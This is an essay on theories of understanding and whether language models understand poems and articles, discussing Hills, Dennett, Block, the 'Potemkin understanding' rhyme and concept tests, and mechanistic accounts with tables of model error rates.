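The widower at the funeral understood the line about the two cups. Whether the model that wrote it also understood it depends partly on what understanding requires, and philosophers disagree about that. Some hold ability accounts, on which anyone who can do the right things with a text understands it. Those who hold process accounts think these abilities must also come from the right kind of inner workings. Others think the words must mean something to the reader, or that the reader must have experienced something like what the words describe.

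Each account of understanding implies a test, and the test has to apply to people too. If ordinary readers fail it, a model's failure can't show that the model lacks something those readers have.

### Understanding as an ability

In "Understanding Why" (2016), the philosopher Alison Hills lists what people can do when they understand why something is so. On her account, a reader who understands why the doctors in the item about the nurses needed fewer attempts with older patients can:

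- follow the explanation when someone else gives it
- put it in their own words
- infer the likely result when told about the training
- name the training as the explanation when told about the result
- draw both kinds of conclusion in similar cases

A summary tests only whether a writer can put things in their own words, and it tests that poorly, because a writer can swap in synonyms without understanding anything. Asking about a similar case is a harder test. Suppose another hospital teaches the method to doctors who treat only teenagers. A reader who understood the item would expect little benefit, because the training made no difference in younger patients. Hills also distinguishes understanding why something is so from merely knowing why. A person can know why by believing what they are told, and a summariser could likewise pass on the right explanation without being able to use it.

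In *Understanding and Its Role in Inquiry*, Rancourt (2016) holds that understanding a subject means being able to extract the relevant information and use it to answer questions about the subject. This account suits articles well. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) also proposes testing people and machines with questions, and lets the tester vary the questions, the answers and the explanations required. The choice of question matters a lot. Anyone with the article in front of them can easily answer "Who taught whom?", but answering "Should the children's hospital copy this?" requires noticing the limit.

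The answers also shouldn't depend on irrelevant details. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* describes a study of 11 language models in which changing the order of multiple-choice answers could affect performance. A teacher might doubt that a student understood the material if the student's mark depended on that order.

In *Poller*, Wang, Wong and colleagues (2026) tried something close to Hills's test with poems. Five professional poets supplied 40 unpublished poems in Chinese, and GPT-4 Turbo interpreted each one under eight headings, such as imagery and rhythm. The poets scored the interpretations of their own poems from 0 (completely wrong) to 100 (completely correct). The average was 79, with the lowest marks for rhythm (76) and the highest for imagery (81). On an ability account, this would be evidence that the model partly understood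 the poems. But the poets didn't score any interpretations by human readers, so we don't know whether 79 is a good mark. GPT-4 Turbo also overrated its interpretations compared with the poets' scores, giving them an average of 93.

Accounts that define understanding as an ability would exclude some people who do understand. A stroke can leave someone unable to speak or write but still able to follow a story, and many people who love a poem can't explain it. A sensible version has to include other signs of understanding, such as pointing to the right picture or laughing at the right line.

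The philosopher Daniel Dennett goes further than most defenders of ability accounts. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he compares a termite mound with the Sagrada Família, Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona. The two look very similar, but Gaudí had a plan and reasons for it, and no termite has either. Dennett calls what the termites have "competence without comprehension". He thinks comprehension comes in degrees and consists of further competences, such as being able to consider alternatives and explain a choice, rather than being a separate ingredient that Gaudí added to his competence.

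On Dennett's view, a model could write the couplet about the kettle without understanding it, just as termites build a mound without understanding what they are building. To find out whether the model understands, one would change something, such as the word "down" at the end of the first line, and see what the model can do.

*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) argues that language models reverse Dennett's order, because they can perfectly explain principles that they can't reliably apply. It calls this "computational split-brain syndrome" and attributes it to the models' architecture. Dennett could answer that explaining a principle is only one more competence, and that a model that has it but lacks the others comprehends very little.

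### Potemkin understanding

The best-known evidence of such a gap includes a test on verse. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o what an ABAB rhyme scheme is. It correctly answered that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. They then gave it a four-line poem with the last word of the third line missing. The first line ended in "out", the second in "frost" and the fourth in "lost", and the third read "Lies a lonely cat, sitting ___". GPT-4o filled the blank with "soft". When asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it seemed to recognise that it doesn't.

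The name comes from Potemkin villages, fake settlements built to impress visitors. Mancoridis and colleagues first ask why a short exam can show that a person understands something. They think it can because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who believes a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will reveal the mistake.

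To make this precise, they let $\mathcal{X}$ be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept. An interpretation $f$ labels each one 1 if it is a valid use of the concept and 0 if it isn't. The correct interpretation is $f^*$, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions $S$ for which

$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

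So a person who answers every question in $S$ correctly must interpret the concept correctly, but a model might not, because its interpretation $f$ may lie outside $\mathcal{F}_h$. If the model answers them all correctly but its interpretation is wrong ($f \neq f^*$), it has potemkin understanding, so passing an exam designed for people would not show that it understands the concept.

For the main experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues used the definition of a concept as the keystone. They tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For each correctly defined concept, the researchers then set three tasks:

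- **Classifying:** say whether an example really is, for instance, a slant rhyme.
- **Writing:** produce an example that meets extra conditions, such as being about friendship, using dialogue and including the word "gravity".
- **Editing:** change an example so that it fits the concept or stops fitting it, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing part.

Across all the concepts, the published "potemkin rates" were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for writing and 0.40 for editing. (The version in the conference proceedings gives 0.44 for classifying, but the seven models' rates average 0.55 there too.) The classifying rate is twice the share of wrong answers, so 0.55 means the models misclassified about 27% of examples. Guessing would misclassify half of them, for a rate of 1.

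The next table shows the share of wrong answers for literary techniques alone, with the doubling removed.

| Model | Classifying | Writing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 31% | 17% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28% | 25% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24% | 42% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20% | 42% | 58% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32% | 64% | 27% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33% | 67% | 44% |

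Each figure for writing and editing is based on at most 12 responses, so the ranking of the models means little. But all seven models made many mistakes with techniques they had just defined.

### How much do the potemkins prove?

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a LessWrong post, objects, among other things, that doubling the failure rates makes the failures look bigger, and gives halved figures instead. But the researchers had doubled only the rate for classifying, so the post's failure rates for writing and editing are half the measured rates.

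The post is right that a human baseline is missing. Students memorise definitions and pass exams without being able to apply them, so a correct definition doesn't show that a person understands the concept either. The writer guesses that people would still make fewer mistakes than the models. Mancoridis and colleagues respond to a similar worry with examples of failures that they think no person who understood the concept would produce, but they chose those examples to make the point.

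The study's own data could have provided part of a human baseline. Three psychologists judged whether the author of a Reddit post showed a particular bias, and the majority view was taken as correct. They had the definition in front of them, so a psychologist who was outvoted had a correct definition but gave what the study counts as a wrong answer. The models got about 35% of these judgments wrong, and it would help to know how often a psychologist did. By the formal definition, a single misjudged example is enough for $f \neq f^*$, so hardly anyone has a perfect grasp of "slant rhyme".

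The tasks also test more than whether a model understands the concept. In game theory, where a model might have to fill a table with payoffs that are all different, the models' examples failed 71% of the time on average, compared with 16% for psychological biases. If the problem were a general gap between defining a concept and using it, the two rates would probably be closer. Some failures probably came from having to meet the extra conditions at the same time.

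A student who had learned English only from books could explain ABAB perfectly and still choose a word that doesn't rhyme. GPT-4o's failed rhyme, "soft", has the same vowel as "frost" and "lost" in most accents, which suggests that the sound of the neighbouring lines caused the mistake. Hanna and Ameisen report a related near miss, in which Qwen-3 models rhymed "craze" with "page". Both mistakes look like problems with sound rather than with the idea of a rhyme scheme. But the student would think that the word rhymed, whereas GPT-4o could apparently detect that "soft" didn't.

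Mancoridis and colleagues tested for that kind of inconsistency. They had nine models write examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked each model, in a separate query, whether its own text was an example. The answers were inconsistent with the original text in about 32% of cases for GPT-4o and about 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but in 2% or less for the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. This is the most convincing part of the study, because a model that rejects its own slant rhyme has made an error in either writing or judging it, whatever people would do. The researchers conclude more generally that the failures come from conflicting representations of a concept, but this test supports that conclusion for only some of the models, since DeepSeek-R1 was almost always consistent and still got 58% of the literary edits wrong.

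In a final test, each model wrote new questions related to ones it had answered correctly, answered them, and then graded its answers. In one case, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, and then rejected the answer. The models' grades differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time. The researchers call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because the test doesn't catch a model that wrongly accepts a bad answer. However, they had also asked the models to plant subtle errors in some answers, and they counted any that the grader missed as misunderstanding, even though people who understand a subject often overlook subtle errors.

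### Do newer models still do it?

All of these models date from early 2025 or before. Studies of newer ones have found related gaps, though with different tasks:

- *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares how well models judge whether an answer is acceptable with how well they list the acceptable answers. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.93 and 0.96 for judging on one set of problems, but listing lagged by 0.26 for GPT-5.1 and 0.08 for Claude. Outside that one-shot setting, GPT-5.1's score for listing rose from 0.67 to 0.98 and its gap almost vanished.
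- *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tests whether models notice when someone has falsified a definition. All the models missed the problem in 69 definitions. In 78 other cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one simpler model rejected.
- *LLMs Got Rhythm?* (2026) asks models to identify types of rhyme in Modern Greek. The best result, from Claude 4.5 with extra help in the prompt, was 53.8%.

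People show the first of these gaps too, since most recognise far more capital cities than they can list. The Greek result is better evidence of how little Greek verse the models have learned from than of whether they understand rhyme.

The false definitions matter more for summaries. One of them described a standby part that takes over when a failure occurs, but left out that the failure has to be in the main part. The simpler models took the text literally and identified the gap. The reasoning models sometimes flagged a problem in their written reasoning and then dismissed it, apparently because they had already learned the correct definition. A summariser with this habit would report what should be in an article rather than what is. The habit shows that knowing a subject well can interfere with reading a text about it, but human proofreaders have the same weakness, so it isn't enough to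 show that a model understands nothing.

### A machine that looks up its answers

A definition of ABAB appears on many web pages, so a model could recite one from memory. The philosopher Ned Block considers an extreme version of this possibility in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagines programmers writing down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour of typing and storing them all in a machine. Each time a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far, and types the next line. The machine would converse as sensibly as its programmers, but Block thinks it would have no intelligence of its own. He concludes that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on what they are.

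Nobody could build this machine. With 20 plausible choices per token, there are about $10^{130}$ possible replies of just a hundred tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about $10^{80}$). A defender of an ability account can therefore say that, in practice, any system that keeps up a long and varied conversation must be doing something cleverer than lookup. This is a good argument for long conversations but not for short tests, because a program could easily store definitions of 32 concepts or a paragraph about the theme of a famous sonnet.

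*Behaviorism and psychologism*, by the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami, agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence but denies that its inner workings are the reason. Ben-Yami compares the machine to a suitor who recites romantic poetry that somebody else whispers to him. On this view, the machine lacks intelligence because its answers, however good, belong to its programmers. The comparison fits a model reciting Shakespeare quite well, but it fits a new couplet less easily, because no person composed the couplet for the model to repeat.

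Block's argument seems to require looking inside people too, yet nobody examines a friend's brain before deciding that the friend understood a poem. Block discusses philosophers who say that if they discovered a crowd of tiny people running their best friend's head, they would still regard the friend as intelligent, since the friend's behaviour would be the same. Someone who accepts Block's conclusion would have to reconsider that judgement. But people can reasonably assume that other human brains work much like their own, and they can't reasonably assume this about a language model. Someone who holds a process account can therefore ask for evidence from inside a model without requiring a brain scan of every reader.

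### Grading the mechanism

Ruling out a lookup table leaves open which mechanisms are good enough. Smith (2014), in *Explanation, understanding, and control*, combines a process account of understanding with an ability account. On this account, to understand why something happened, a person must represent a successful explanation and be able to form rational intentions with it in a range of conditions. This excludes a textbook, which contains the explanation but can't use it. It would also exclude any model that has no intentions, however well the model represents the explanation.

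Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, don't ask for a single verdict. They argue that research on models' inner workings makes it hard to maintain that models merely imitate linguistic patterns, but only if one has a theory of understanding to interpret the results. Theirs has three tiers:

1. **Conceptual understanding:** the model has features that connect the different forms in which one thing appears. Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for smallness, which are active in English, French and Chinese, would qualify.
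2. **Understanding of the state of the world:** the model links features into facts and keeps track of what changes. Othello-GPT does this with the board.
3. **Principled understanding:** the model replaces many memorised facts with one mechanism that covers them all, like the small network that stopped memorising sums and began to rotate numbers around a circle.

In the couplet, a feature for the sound shared by "down" and "town" belongs to the first tier. The second tier would require the model to keep track of the fact that rain is falling and everyone is asleep. A model could easily represent the sound without the scene, and it would then understand the rhyme at one level but not understand the night in the town at all. Summarising the item about the nurses depends mostly on the second tier, since the model has to keep track of who taught whom.

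The scheme leaves open how reliable a mechanism has to be. The transformers trained on Manhattan taxi routes tracked their position well enough for a probe to read it, but still got lost after a detour. If a model used a cruder mechanism on a particular text, we learn little about how well it understood that text from grading its best mechanism.

Beckmann and Queloz point out that models differ from people because they run very different mechanisms in parallel. In a simple example, a model gets from Dallas to Austin through Texas and by a shortcut at the same time. Running mechanisms in parallel can't by itself disqualify models from understanding, because people do it too. According to a standard theory of reading, skilled readers recognise familiar words at sight and sound out unfamiliar ones, with both processes running at once. People also guess the gist of an article from its headline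 and a few familiar phrases. On a process account, they haven't understood the article when they do this, and that seems right.

### Meaning and experience

In accounts based on meaning, understanding depends on whether the words refer to anything and whether the reader can work out what the writer intended. Searle's Chinese room and Bender and Koller's octopus both rely on accounts of this kind. By Bender and Koller's requirement, a person who takes an ironic article at face value has not understood it, which is a fair judgement.

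Lin thinks understanding also requires experience. He cites the thought experiment about Mary, who studies everything there is to know about colour in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something pink, she seems to learn something new. Lin thinks a language model is far worse off than Mary, because it has no experience of anything.

A strict version of this requirement would exclude many human readers. Most people who read the item about the nurses have never put a drip into anyone, and a teenager may understand an elegy before anyone close to them has died. Lin himself mentions Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind and wrote that pink made her think of "a baby's cheek, or a gentle southern breeze". He says her other senses gave her a scaffold for ideas about colour. He also cites evidence that people blind from birth can infer much about what animals look like, though their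 knowledge doesn't perfectly match that of sighted people, especially for colour.

So Lin can require some experience without requiring experience of everything in the text. Keller meets that requirement and a model trained only on text does not, but meeting it no longer shows that someone has understood a particular poem. Two people who have heard rain all their lives can read the same couplet, and one may miss the point. Something else must explain the difference, such as what they can do with the poem or how they processed it.

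### What each account requires

In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) survey the arguments about whether models understand language, and the situations it describes, in any humanlike sense. According to *Understanding Understanding*, they conclude that researchers need to define different modes of understanding, and that a machine's understanding may differ from a person's. They don't offer their own definition.

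This is a sensible way to avoid arguing about one word, but if every success counts as a new mode of understanding, no result can show that a model failed to understand. A mode is useful only if it also predicts mistakes. For example, a model that understands verse only through patterns of sound should keep the rhyme but lose track of the story when the story changes.

The table shows what each account would require for the couplet about the sleeping town and the summary of the item about the nurses. The last column lists people who would not count as understanding under that account.

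| Account | The couplet | The summary | Human readers it would exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | The model can explain why "town" works and "gown" doesn't, and can rewrite the second line when the rain wakes everyone or the first line ends differently. | The model reports the result with its limit, and can say what to expect at a hospital that treats only teenagers. | People who follow a text but can't show it, unless the test accepts signs other than words |
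| Process | A representation of the quiet town, and not only of a sound or a word, shapes the line. When researchers change it, the line changes to match. | The model represents who taught whom and which patients benefited. When researchers change either, the summary changes to match. | People who guess the gist from a headline and familiar phrases |
| Meaning | "Rain" and "town" refer to rain and a town, and the model uses them to convey something to a reader. | The model's words refer to the nurses and doctors in the article, and it has worked out what the journalist wanted to report. | People who miss irony or mistake the writer's purpose |
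| Experience | The model has heard rain, or has had other experiences that help it imagine a rainy night. | The model has experienced something, such as pain or being cared for, that gives it an idea of what a drip involves. | On a strict version, blind readers of a poem about colour and most readers of the item about drips |
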